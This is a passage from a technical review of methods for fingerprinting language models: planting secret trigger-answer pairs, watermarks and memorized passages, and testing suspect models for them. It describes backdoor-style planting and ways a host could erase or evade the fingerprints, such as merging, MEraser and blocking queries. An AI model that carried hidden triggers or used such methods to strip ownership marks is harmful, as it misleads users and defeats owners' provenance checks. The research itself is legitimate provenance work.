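The first term links the trigger to its answer, and the second keeps the change small. The third protects pairs the owner has already planted, whose keys are in $K_p$. $K_0$ contains keys from a large sample of ordinary text. The condition on the right requires the edit to leave the model's handling of that text unchanged, though in practice the edit meets this condition only approximately. A formula gives the solution directly, so planting ten pairs in Llama 2 7B took less than two minutes on one processor.

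Wang and colleagues tried the same editing procedure with garbled triggers, which produced the right answer only 7% of the time, compared with 100% for natural triggers. This reverses the usual ranking, but the garbled triggers mostly failed before any further training, so the experiment can't show which kind would have lasted longer.

Their results for ordinary fine-tuning are more informative about persistence. Models fine-tuned this way on the natural pairs gave the set answers 73% of the time before further LoRA training and 74% afterwards. The main difficulty was planting the pairs properly. Later training hardly weakened them, although the usual account of the trade-off predicts that they would fade.

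FPEdit's triggers have a low perplexity, but most people don't type two-word labels in capitals into a chatbot. Some of the answers would also look odd to a reader, such as "MICROSOFT" in reply to "MODEL OWNER" from a model that Meta made. Others are ordinary enough that an unrelated model might well give them, such as "TRANSFORMER", the standard design for language models, in reply to "CORE ARCHITECTURE". Wang and colleagues had aimed for answers that an unedited model was unlikely to give.

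None of 1,000 Alpaca queries set off a planted answer in any of the four models. But Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study in which natural-language triggers of this kind caused false activations about 60% of the time when they appeared at the end of a sentence. Both findings can be true because Alpaca queries rarely end with such a phrase.

Merging also weakens FPEdit, whose success rate fell from 99% to 58% when the fingerprinted model's share of the merge dropped from 80% to 70%. Wang and colleagues tested FPEdit against MEraser, which tries to remove unknown fingerprints by training the model on deliberately mismatched questions and answers. After 50 passes through this data, the model still gave 77% of the planted answers. The researchers note that an attacker who knew the planted question-answer pairs could target them directly, so FPEdit also depends on secrecy.

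Cui and colleagues found lower persistence than originally reported when they compared FPEdit with their own method. Fine-tuning on Alpaca reduced FPEdit's success rate from 95% to 78% on Qwen3.5 9B and from 92% to 52% on Qwen3.5 0.8B. The models and fine-tuning settings differed from those in the original tests, so the original range of 94–100% may be too high for newer or smaller models.

### Rules that depend on a conversation or a style

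The CTCC trigger is a contradiction between two messages, such as a user writing "I don't like drinking water" and later "I drank three bottles of water today". The owner uses LoRA to train the model on about 2,000 example conversations of three kinds. Some contain a contradiction and end with the secret answer. Others start with the same first message but continue consistently and get a normal reply, which teaches the model to react to the contradiction and not to every conversation about drinking water. The rest are ordinary conversations.

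The researchers tested new contradictions alongside those from the training data, since an owner would need new ones if a host blocked the old ones. The success rate was at least 78% in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three fine-tuning datasets. It was 41% for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

People do contradict themselves in real conversations, so false activations are a concern. *CTCC* reports none in 200 natural conversations or in 5,000 examples from Dolly. The second test is weak, because Dolly consists of single instructions and offers little opportunity for one message to contradict another. The researchers also argue that a contradiction must occur at exactly the right two positions. In a conversation with $i$ user messages, a contradiction between two randomly chosen messages falls on the right pair with probability

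$$p=\frac{2}{i(i-1)}.$$

This is 1/6 for four messages but 1 for two, and the main experiments placed the trigger in the first two messages. The argument therefore offers no protection to a user whose second message contradicts the first.

The researchers had not yet tested CTCC against MEraser. They also didn't know whether a fingerprint planted in a base model would carry over to other models in the same family. A version that needed three messages was slightly less robust.

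DNF trains the model to reply "I AM A LIVE" only when a query has both a particular style and a particular detail of wording. In the programming version, the query contains code in which one variable has a planted name such as "fp_D98904". In the other version, the user writes in Shakespearean English and makes certain word substitutions. As with CTCC, the training data includes examples that meet only one condition and have normal replies.

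The variable name in DNF's programming version is an arbitrary string, so it is still a strange trigger. It is better hidden, though, because the surrounding code conceals it from a filter that averages perplexity over the whole query.

The team planted DNF, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash fingerprints in Mistral 7B with the same LoRA settings, then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from Dolly or from UltraChat, a collection of conversations.

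| Fingerprint | After Dolly | After UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, garbled key | 100% | 100% |
| DNF, Shakespearean | 76% | 89% |
| DNF, programming | 34% | 98% |
| Chain & Hash, natural question | 0% | 0% |

*DNF* concludes from such results that rarer or more stylized triggers resist further training better, which supports the trade-off. The Dolly column fits this conclusion, but in the UltraChat column the programming version did better than the Shakespearean one, which the paper describes as consistently stronger. How a trigger relates to the host's data may matter more than how rare it is in general.

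Whether a fingerprint survives merging also depends heavily on the merging method. The team combined each fingerprinted model with a donor by task arithmetic, which adds up the changes in the models' weights, and by TIES, which first discards small and conflicting changes. When the fingerprinted model had a 30% share of the merge, the Shakespearean fingerprint survived task arithmetic in 0%, 0% and 18% of queries on the three models. With TIES, the rates were 59%, 78% and 100%.

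CTCC and DNF mostly move the visible trace from the query to the answer, since a fixed reply such as "I AM A LIVE" would stand out even after a readable query.

A host may still find it hard to discover the secret reply in advance. The DNF team tried to elicit it by having the model generate text from each token in its vocabulary, which exposed Instructional Fingerprinting's secret reply but never DNF's. The team leaves open whether DNF fingerprints carry over to related models.

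### Sentences that mix languages

Cui and colleagues based their code-mixing fingerprints on a guess that most hosts fine-tune on English or Chinese, which should change little in the parts of a model that handle less common languages. A sentence that mixes several of those languages might survive fine-tuning almost as well as gibberish, even though it consists of real words. It is also unlikely to come up by accident.

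The owner starts with a sentence in one of twelve languages, including Bengali, Turkish and Vietnamese. A rule then decides which noun phrases to replace with equivalents from another language. It gives each word $w$ a "semantic density":

$$D(w)=\frac{SI(w)}{L(w)}.$$

$SI(w)$ is the average distance between the word's embedding and those of its nearest neighbors in the target language, and $L(w)$ is the number of tokens in the word. The owner replaces a word only if the new one has a higher density, which favors short words without close equivalents. The owner also borrows grammar from another language, such as its word order or suffixes.

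The mixed-language trigger sentence still looks strange by itself. Two common language-identification programs flagged 37% of these sentences on average as mixed or in the wrong language. The owner therefore places the sentence inside a natural question with some cultural context, written mainly in one language. This reduced the rate to 4%, compared with 3% for entirely natural questions.

To plant the pairs, Cui and colleagues use editing similar to FPEdit's and then adjust the result. If $P$ keeps only the directions the model uses most for the fingerprint's language, the final change is

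$$\Delta'=(1-\alpha)\Delta+\alpha\,\Delta P.$$

Most of the paper's experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.25, which keeps the part of the edit inside those directions at full strength and shrinks the rest by a quarter. On the smallest model, this raised the success rate before further training from 88% to 93%.

Cui and colleagues also tested their guess directly by measuring the average size of the gradients that fine-tuning on Alpaca sent to the embeddings of different triggers. The average was 0.072 for tokens from natural English triggers, 0.003 for those from mixed-language triggers, and 0.0002 for those from garbled triggers. By this measure, mixed languages lie between the two extremes, so the method reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. However, the measurement covers only the embeddings, not the model's inner layers.

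How well the fingerprints persist depends heavily on model size. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, about 88% of the fingerprints still worked on the two larger models in the main comparison, but only 55% did on Qwen3.5 0.8B. Pruning 40% of the weights left between 9% and 18% working. Cui and colleagues name heavy pruning and merging as open problems.

The comparison with ordinary LoRA planting also probably contains a mistake. The LoRA figures for Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.2 3B are identical to two decimal places, both before modification and after each of six modifications. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same results throughout, so the reported advantage over LoRA is unreliable for at least one of them.

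### A watermark that appears only in French

A fingerprint can also be a tendency across many replies instead of a set answer. PROSE, a method from September 2026, looks for such a tendency in the structure of a model's conclusions, and its developers verified ownership in all 57 combinations they tested. Gloaguen and colleagues use word choice. Their model leaves a statistical watermark in its replies to French queries and writes normally otherwise. French is their main example, but an owner could choose another subject.

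As in the best-known text watermark, a secret key determines at each step which tokens to favor (the "green" ones) and which not (the "red" ones). The watermark adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token. If the green tokens had a total probability of $G$ before, they now have

$$G'=\frac{G e^{\delta}}{G e^{\delta}+1-G}.$$

With $\delta=2$, the watermark raises the total probability of green tokens, $G$, from 0.25 to 0.71. But if a red token has almost all the probability, so that $G$ starts at 0.01, it rises to only 0.07. The watermark therefore works best on subjects where the model has many reasonable ways to continue.

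To build the watermark into the weights, the owner trains the model to imitate it and keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $p_0$, as a teacher. For French texts, the loss compares the trained model $p_\theta$ with the teacher's probabilities after the watermark has shifted them:

$$L_{\mathrm{wm}}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{WM}\big[p_0(\cdot\mid x^{<t})\big]\ \Big\|\ p_\theta(\cdot\mid x^{<t})\Big).$$

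For all other texts, the model should stay close to the unmodified teacher. The second loss adds up every increase in a token's probability:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}}=\sum_t\sum_v \max\big(p_\theta(v\mid x^{<t})-p_0(v\mid x^{<t}),\,0\big).$$

If one token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 at the expense of another's, that step contributes 0.1 to the loss. The loss is zero only if the two models agree completely. Each training step takes one sample of French text and one of other text and reduces $L_{\mathrm{wm}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{reg}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

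To test a suspect, the owner sends 1,000 French queries and accepts up to 200 tokens of each reply. The owner joins the replies together, removes duplicates, and uses the secret key to count the green tokens. If $\gamma$ is the share expected by chance, $\hat\gamma$ the observed share and $N$ the number of tokens, the test statistic is

$$Z=\frac{\hat\gamma-\gamma}{\beta\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/N}},$$

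where $\beta$ corrects the estimate of random variation. Without a watermark, $Z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the owner can choose a threshold for any desired false-positive rate.

Suppose a host's fine-tuning has almost erased the watermark, so the green share is 26% instead of the expected 25%, and take $\beta$ to be 1 for simplicity. A single reply of 200 tokens then gives a $Z$ of only 0.3, which could easily occur by chance. A hundred such replies give 3.3, a value that would be reached by chance in about one in 2,000 tests. With 1,000 replies, $Z$ is about 10, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

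Because the test is this sensitive, even a slight flaw in its assumptions could incriminate an innocent model. With 200,000 tokens, a deviation of only 0.2 percentage points gives a $Z$ of about 2. Gloaguen and colleagues detected no watermark in the three original models. An owner could strengthen the evidence by repeating the test on the suspect's replies with many unrelated keys, none of which should produce a detection.

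The test detected the watermark in all five runs for each modification of the three fingerprinted models. The modifications included 4-bit quantization, pruning half of the weights, and fine-tuning on Alpaca, Dolly or mathematical problems. Others targeted this watermark specifically. Fine-tuning on French conversations weakened the signal in each reply, as did a paraphrasing model built to remove such watermarks, but 1,000 replies together still contained enough of it to detect. When the host told the model to answer in English, its replies to the French queries still contained a weak watermark.

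Of these methods, this one most clearly challenges the trade-off between stealth and robustness. The owner asks ordinary questions, the replies are fluent, and no single reply has to survive the host's changes. The trace is spread so thinly across the answers that a reader would be unlikely to notice it. Earlier research showed that specially designed prompts can reveal a watermark, but a host would first have to know which subject to examine.

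Average benchmark scores changed by no more than about one percentage point. The largest drop, from 37% to 31%, was on a programming test with the smallest model, and Gloaguen and colleagues attribute it to the general sensitivity of small models to fine-tuning. Scores on a French benchmark fell by one to three points. The researchers acknowledge that the watermark may make the model worse for some users, in this case those writing in French.

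The method also depends on keeping the subject secret. A host that found out the subject was French could refuse every French query, which Gloaguen and colleagues consider a significant loss for the host. It would be a significant loss for a general chatbot, but a company whose customers all write in English would lose very little by blocking French.

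## Planting a memory and reading it from probabilities

Trigger-response fingerprints and the French watermark both appear in a suspect model's output. With EverTracer, the owner instead trains the model on a few ordinary passages and later checks whether a suspect model gives those exact passages higher probabilities than expected, so the suspect model doesn't need to produce any particular reply.

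The idea comes from membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers mostly use such tests to study privacy, and *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) lists clinical records among the data they can expose. An outsider who runs the test has to guess which texts to try and has no control over how the developer trained the model. The test is much easier for the owner of a fingerprint, who chooses the texts, decides how often to repeat them, and keeps similar texts aside for comparison.

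### Splitting the text and training two models

The owner can take the fingerprint from any collection of natural text. Xu and colleagues used AG News, a set of short news items, and XSum, a set of longer news articles. The owner trains the model on 100 passages as the fingerprint and trains a separate reference model on another 1,000. The owner later uses the remaining passages, which neither model was trained on, to measure false positives.

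The split should be random, so that the planted passages differ from the unseen ones only in having been planted. This also protects other developers from a false match. AG News and XSum are public, and another company may well have trained a model on all of XSum. That model would have memorized the planted and unseen passages to about the same extent, so the test should find no difference.

EverTracer minimizes the training loss on whole passages because it has no separate answer to train on. Its evidence is how well the model predicts those passages.

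The developers used LoRA to plant passages in Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained Mistral on its 100 passages for 10 epochs, the other three models on theirs for 20, and each reference model on its 1,000 passages for four. A training run took less than half an hour and about 16 gigabytes of GPU memory. The fingerprinted models were trained on each of their passages up to five times as often as the reference models were on theirs, although the developers call the procedure symmetric. This imbalance probably helps, because the reference model should learn what news prose is like without memorizing particular passages.

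### Why a memorized passage sits at a peak

A low loss on a text, meaning that the model gives it a high probability, suggests that the model memorized it. But Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* that models also give high probabilities to short, simple or repetitive sentences, whether or not they were trained on them. An outsider could correct for this with a reference model, but seldom has suitable data to train one. Mattern and colleagues instead compare the text's loss with the loss on slightly altered versions of it, which they call neighbors.

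Suppose a model trains repeatedly on the sentence "The storm closed the harbor on Tuesday". Each repetition makes "harbor" more likely after "The storm closed the". Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, alternatives such as "airport" and "bridge" become less likely as a group. The model also learns to predict the rest of the sentence from the original wording, so it predicts those later words less well if "harbor" is changed. The memorized sentence is then at a local peak of likelihood, meaning that the model gives it a higher probability than close variants. A model that had only become better at predicting news about storms would instead give higher probabilities to all these versions.

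To make neighbors, Mattern and colleagues had BERT replace one word at a time with a close substitute. If BERT saw only a gap after "The movie was", it might replace "great" with "bad", so they left it a blurred trace of the original word. Writing $\ell$ for the loss, they count a text $x$ with neighbors $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_n$ as training data if

$$\ell(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\tilde x_i)<\gamma,$$

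where $\gamma$ is a threshold, normally below zero.

They tested this on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 60,000 news summaries. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen texts, comparing neighbors identified 8.3% of the training texts, while loss alone identified 3.5%. Reference models trained on other news data identified at most 4.9%, but one trained on different summaries from the same source identified 18.9%. Individual texts were therefore hard to recognize with any of these methods. A reference model trained on closely matching text helped most. An outsider rarely has such a model, but EverTracer's owner can easily make one.

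### From neighbors to curvature

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, combined neighbors with a reference model. Since an outsider lacks the original data, they prompted the target model with short pieces of text and trained the reference model on its output. They also gave the neighbor comparison a mathematical basis.

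Treat a passage as a point $x$ and a small change to it as a step $z$. If $p$ is the log-likelihood, $g$ its slope at $x$, and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, then for steps in opposite directions

$$p(x\pm z)\approx p(x)\pm g\cdot z+\tfrac{1}{2}z^{\top}Hz.$$

Averaging the two and subtracting $p(x)$ removes the slope:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x+z)+p(x-z)\big]-p(x)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}z^{\top}Hz.$$

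Only the curvature in the direction of $z$ remains. The likelihood falls off on every side of a peak, so this curvature is negative.

Words have no exact opposites in this sense, so the method approximates them. Fu and colleagues hide 20% of a text's tokens and have T5, a model trained to fill gaps, suggest replacements. For a token $t$ with replacement $t^+$, the opposite replacement is the token whose embedding is closest to $2e(t)-e(t^+)$, where $e$ gives a token's embedding. This places the original's embedding roughly midway between those of the two replacements. The pairing seems to matter little. On LLaMA 7B, the average AUC was 0.930 with paired variants and 0.918 with unpaired ones.

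EverTracer makes five pairs of variants for each passage, replacing 30% of the tokens. Its developers illustrate this with a sentence about protecting babies by giving a woman antibiotics during labor. One variant changes "Babies" to "Children" and "woman" to "mother", and the other changes them to "Adults" and "father". Any language model would assign a low probability to a father being given antibiotics during labor. Mattern and colleagues wanted neighbors that could replace the original in almost any context, but these variants often can't, so a passage will usually have a lower loss than its variants even in a model that wasn't trained on it. EverTracer relies on the reference model to correct for this.

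### The formulas and a sign error

For a suspect model $S$, a passage $x$ and $K=5$ pairs of variants, Xu and colleagues define the probabilistic variation as

$$\tilde p_S(x)=\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[p_S(x_k^+)+p_S(x_k^-)\big]-p_S(x).$$

They calculate the same quantity for the reference model $R$ and subtract it, which gives the calibrated signal

$$\Delta\tilde p(x)=\tilde p_S(x)-\tilde p_R(x).$$

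They define $p$ as the log-likelihood and count a passage as memorized if $\Delta\tilde p(x)\ge\gamma$. As printed, this rule would accept the passages that show the least sign of memorization. A memorized passage has a higher log-likelihood than its variants, so its variation is negative, and stronger memorization makes it more negative.

The mistake seems to have come from the earlier work. Its first version, *Practical Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* by Fu, Wang and colleagues, states that a text with lower variation is more likely to be at a peak. It accepts a text if the calibrated variation is at or below the threshold. The later version reversed the inequality but kept the formula, and EverTracer uses the same formula with the reversed inequality.

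Either of two changes would correct the printed rule. One is to keep the log-likelihood and accept values at or below the threshold. This fits EverTracer's definition of the fingerprint success rate, which uses the largest threshold that accepts no more than 5% of unseen passages. Under the printed rule, a higher threshold accepts fewer passages, so a high enough threshold would meet the 5% limit by accepting none.

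Alternatively, the owner could keep the printed inequality and read $p$ as the loss. A maximum in likelihood is a minimum in loss, where the curvature is positive. This reading would match an appendix to *EverTracer* that describes memorized texts as lying in areas of positive curvature. The slip probably didn't affect the experiments, because scoring passages with the wrong sign would have given an AUC of about 0.01 instead of 0.99.

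In terms of loss, the formulas become

$$V_S(x)=\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\ell_S(x_k^+)+\ell_S(x_k^-)\big]-\ell_S(x),\qquad C(x)=V_S(x)-V_R(x),$$

and a passage counts as memorized if $C(x)\ge\gamma$. $V_S$ is how much the loss rises when someone alters the passage, and $C$ is how much more it rises in the suspect model than in the reference model.

### A worked example

The table gives invented per-token losses for two texts. The owner planted the first text in the model that the suspect derives from. The second is an unseen weather report made up of stock phrases.

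| Text | Model | Loss on the original | Average loss on variants | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage | Suspect | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Planted passage | Reference | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Unseen weather report | Suspect | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Unseen weather report | Reference | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The calibrated signal for the planted passage is 1.4 minus 0.3, or 1.1. For the weather report it is 1.3 minus 1.2, or 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would separate them.

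The suspect has a slightly lower loss on the weather report than on the planted passage, so a test based on loss alone would choose the wrong text. Changing a word raises the suspect's loss by nearly the same amount on both, because a stock phrase with a changed word is less predictable for any model, so a test based on that rise would have trouble separating them. A tester needs the reference model to see that the weather report would be easy to predict without any planting.

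The planted passage does not have to be the suspect model's most likely output. A loss of 1.0 per token corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37, which is often too low for a model to recite a passage word for word. A trigger-response fingerprint fails once another reply becomes more likely than the set answer, but the signal from the planted passages' probabilities can weaken gradually and still be measurable across 100 passages.

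The test requires many queries, however, and access to token probabilities. Each passage comes with ten variants, so the owner has to score 1,100 texts for the fingerprint alone, and more for the unseen passages. A host might become suspicious if it received eleven versions of the same news item together. Variants with 30% of their tokens replaced may also look stranger than the originals. The developers report low perplexities for "fingerprint inputs" but don't say whether these include the variants.

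### Results on unmodified models

Before anyone had altered the fingerprinted models, the test worked almost perfectly.

| Planted text | Falcon 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| XSum | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are fingerprint success rates. The AUC was at least 0.99 in every case. In the same experiments, Instructional Fingerprinting scored 100% on all four models, and Chain & Hash scored 90% or 100%.

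The percentages mean different things for the two kinds of fingerprint. A trigger's success rate measures how often the model gives the set answer, which an unrelated model would almost never give. EverTracer's 97% means that the test recognized 97% of the planted passages at a threshold that also wrongly accepted up to 5% of the unseen ones. An unrelated model should therefore score around 5%, although EverTracer reports that such models typically score near zero. The 5% limit applies to single passages, and the owner judges a model on all of them together, so the limit doesn't imply that the test would implicate one innocent model in twenty.

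### What the reference model contributes

The reference model matters most after a host has changed the suspect model. The developers planted AG News passages in their Llama 2 model, fine-tuned it on three public datasets, and ran the test with and without calibration.

| Further fine-tuning on | FSR without reference | FSR with reference | AUC without reference | AUC with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
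| Alpaca | 12% | 79% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| ShareGPT | 15% | 76% | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Dolly | 16% | 78% | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Some memory was still detectable without the reference model, with an AUC of 0.71. But enough unseen passages also scored high that a threshold that rejected 95% of unseen passages also rejected most of the planted ones. Subtracting the reference model's variation removed much of the difference between passages that was unrelated to the fingerprint.

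The experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest that calibration against a reference model contributes more to the attack's performance than the variants do. On LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on AG News, the complete method reached an AUC of 0.903, which fell to 0.641 without the reference model. When they kept the reference model and compared only the probability of the original text, the AUC was 0.885. They suggest leaving out the variants when an attacker wants to send fewer queries.

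An owner might be able to do the same. EverTracer tests the variation with and without a reference model, but it doesn't test plain loss with one. If plain loss worked almost as well, the owner would need 100 scores instead of 1,100 and would never have to send oddly altered news items. Planted passages may behave differently from the texts Fu and colleagues studied, though, because the models trained on far fewer of them.

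Needing only one reference model is also modest by the standards of membership inference. The strongest attacks need tens to hundreds, according to Dodd, Krčo and colleagues in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*. Those attacks are meant to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, which is harder than determining whether a model has memorized an unusual number of passages from a list.

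### Does the fingerprint avoid overfitting?

The EverTracer paper contrasts its method with trigger-response fingerprints, which depend on deliberate overfitting. It says the method works "without invoking any explicit overfitting" and cites research showing that language models can memorize text before they overfit. That research doesn't establish that a model trained 20 times on the same 100 passages has avoided overfitting.

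Fu and colleagues make the claim testable by defining the start of overfitting as the first pass through the training data after which perplexity on held-out text begins to rise. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 texts and stopped early to avoid reaching that point. Their LLaMA 7B model had a perplexity of 9.03 on training texts and 9.13 on test texts for AG News, and 7.35 and 7.65 for XSum. The model predicted new articles nearly as well as the ones it had trained on, yet the membership test had an AUC above 0.9. This is good evidence that memorization can be detected without much overfitting.

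The EverTracer paper reports neither early stopping nor the perplexity of unseen text during training, so its results can't show whether the models overfitted by this definition. Some of them probably did. A large model could learn little about news in general from one hundred news items, and after the first few passes most of the improvement probably came from remembering particular wording. An AUC of 0.99 also means that the models responded very differently to the planted passages than to unseen passages of the same kind.

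Other results suggest that the fingerprint doesn't need such a small training set. EverTracer's developers also planted between 100 and 10,000 AG News texts in Falcon 7B. With 10,000 texts and 10 passes, the success rate was 93.5% and the AUC was 0.98. Fu and colleagues got an AUC of 0.898 with the same model, dataset, number of texts and maximum number of passes. EverTracer may have done better because it trained its reference model on real text from the same source, or because it didn't use early stopping. An owner could find out which by tracking held-out perplexity and stopping training when it begins to rise.

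A planted news item can still disrupt a model less than a garbled trigger does, even if the model overfits to it. The model doesn't have to learn an absurd answer, and whatever it learns besides the exact wording is ordinary English. The effect on benchmark scores depends on the text chosen. However, repeating a passage many times in training also makes the model more likely to recite it when a user happens to type its opening.

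### Text designed to be memorable

Instead of repeating ordinary text many times, an owner could write text that a model memorizes more easily. Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, proposes this for a related purpose, which is to help authors prove that a company trained a model on their documents. Before publishing a document, the author adds a small detail that looks natural but is unlikely to occur elsewhere. There are five kinds:

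- a rare but real word, such as "vellichor"
- an invented technical phrase, such as one that mentions a "Weinberg transform"
- an unusual word order, such as "system-automated processing"
- a plausible but distinctive claim about a subject
- a unique identifier in the comments of a computer program

To test a model, the author compares the log-probabilities of 30 queries about these details with those of matched control queries. A $t$-test gives the probability $P$ of seeing a difference this large by chance, and the score is $\Phi^{-1}(1-P)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. A threshold of 1.645 keeps the false-positive rate at about 5%.

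Weinberg reports an AUC of 0.892 overall, 0.903 for code identifiers and 0.875 for unusual word order, but trained no models. All 36,000 trials are random draws from normal distributions, and a formula fixes in advance how far training shifts the average. The formula gives code identifiers a bonus of 0.021 and unusual word order 0.013, so the ranking largely follows from the formula's assumptions. The simulated log-probabilities for untrained models center on 0.5, although a real log-probability can't be above zero.

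The proposal is still a reasonable hypothesis for EverTracer. A news item with one rare word or an invented fact might need fewer repetitions than a typical news item and would look almost as natural. Testing this would require planting both kinds of passage in the same model and comparing how strongly each shows up in the model's probabilities.

### ForgetMark: planting a gap

EverTracer makes chosen texts more probable, whereas *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to stop giving certain answers it used to give. ForgetMark's fingerprint is a set of questions that the model answers unusually badly.

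The ForgetMark team first had GPT-4 write 500 short, readable questions with specific answers and screened them by hand. The model to be fingerprinted then answered each question three times. For a question $k$ with answers $v_1,\dots,v_M$, where $M=3$, the team calculated

$$U(k)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\log p\big(v_j^t\mid k,v_j^{<t}\big),$$

which is the average loss of the model's own answers. A low value means that the model was confident. Since the formula adds up the loss over all tokens, it also favors short answers. The team kept the 100 questions with the lowest values and chose the most likely answer to each.

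The next step is unlearning. Using LoRA, the owner minimizes

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(k,v)\in F}\big[\log p(v\mid k)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

$F$ contains the 100 chosen questions and answers, and $R$ contains 900 ordinary Alpaca examples. Minimizing the first term makes the chosen answers less likely, and minimizing the second keeps the ordinary answers likely. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the balance between the two terms. After training, the chosen answers had a probability of about $10^{-17}$.

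To test a suspect model, the owner asks the questions and checks whether the old answers are missing. If the owner can see the model's probabilities, a question counts as a success when the old answer has a probability below 0.001. If the owner can see only text, it counts when the reply has almost no overlap with the old answer, as measured by ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Both versions of the test had a 100% success rate on the fingerprinted model.

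A suspect model's failure to answer a question is evidence of copying only if unrelated models can answer it. Selecting questions by confidence makes this more likely. Before unlearning, the selected answers had an average probability of 0.66 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.38 in the unrelated Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.09 and 0.08 for randomly chosen pairs. The team set its thresholds on unrelated models and reports almost no false positives.

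Even so, failing to answer is weaker evidence than giving a secret answer, because a model can fail for many reasons. A much smaller model may not know the facts. A service that refuses every question would score 100% on the text version of the test. Long answers are also a problem if the owner uses the probability of the whole answer, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each bring it below 0.001. An owner could guard against these errors by adding control questions of similar difficulty that the fingerprinted model can still answer, because it would be much harder to explain why a suspect failed only on the chosen questions.

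ForgetMark's queries are easy to hide. Their average perplexity was 56 when measured with GPT-2 and 26 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, both lower than the figures for Alpaca's instructions. The host also can't search for a secret reply, because ForgetMark doesn't use one. The host might still notice that its model fails on easy questions, but only if someone asks them.

The unlearning did little damage with 100 questions, lowering the average score of Qwen2.5 7B on 18 tests from 0.640 to 0.631. The score stayed at 0.640 with 25 questions but fell to 0.593 with 200.

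The gap survived merging well when a fingerprinted Mistral 7B was combined with Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. With task arithmetic, all the missing answers stayed missing when each model supplied half of the merge. When the fingerprinted model's share was 30%, 89% were still missing, but at 20% only 11% were. With TIES merging, all of them stayed missing even at a 10% share.

Further fine-tuning was much more damaging. As the team trained the fingerprinted Mistral on UltraChat conversations, the lost answers gradually came back.

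| Training steps | Success rate from probabilities | Success rate from text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 23% | 18% |

ForgetMark describes this recovery as inherent to unlearning. Unlearning seems to have suppressed the answers without removing all the knowledge behind them, so training on ordinary conversations could restore them. When a host trains a model to answer questions well, the gradients probably weaken a fingerprint that consists of answering some questions badly.

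## Using the memory that ordinary training leaves behind

A model owner who uses EverTracer has to plant passages before releasing the model. An owner who planted nothing may still be able to use a trace of ordinary training. Developers usually shuffle their training texts at random, and a language model retains texts from late in training slightly better than texts from early in training. A copy inherits this pattern, so it tends to assign higher probabilities to texts that came later in the owner's training run.

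Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned this pattern into a test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They named it after palimpsests, reused parchments on which the scraped-off writing still shows faintly. The fingerprint is latent, like EverTracer's, but intrinsic rather than invasive.

### Why recent texts leave a stronger trace

Training on a text lowers a model's loss on it, and later training on other texts gradually undoes part of the improvement. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) shows this for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After a single exposure to a text, the model's loss on it fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then gradually rose to between 2.50 and 2.55.

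Potts, who helped develop the test, also compares a model's loss on training texts from different points in one run. At step 80,000, the loss was lowest on texts from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It was highest on texts from step 100,000, which the model had not seen yet. A model that saw the data in a different order showed no such ranking.

*Position* (2026) recounts that early experiments on Pythia, a family of open models, suggested that training order made no difference to memorization, but that later studies with better methods found that it did. Potts thinks the early experiments missed the effect because they counted only texts that a model could reproduce word for word. That count leaves out the small differences in probability that the test depends on.

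### The test on six texts

The owner takes $n$ training texts, notes the position $t_i$ of each in the training run, and obtains the suspect model's log-likelihood for each text. The owner then calculates the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a text's rank by log-likelihood and its rank by training position. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

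Some texts are easy to predict regardless of training order. As with EverTracer, the owner can correct for this by subtracting each text's log-likelihood under a reference model, here one that did not see the texts in the same order. The table gives invented per-token figures for six texts.

| Training position | Suspect | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −2.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −3.40 | −3.45 | 0.05 |
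| 3 | −1.50 | −1.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | −2.80 | −2.87 | 0.07 |
| 5 | −3.10 | −3.16 | 0.06 |
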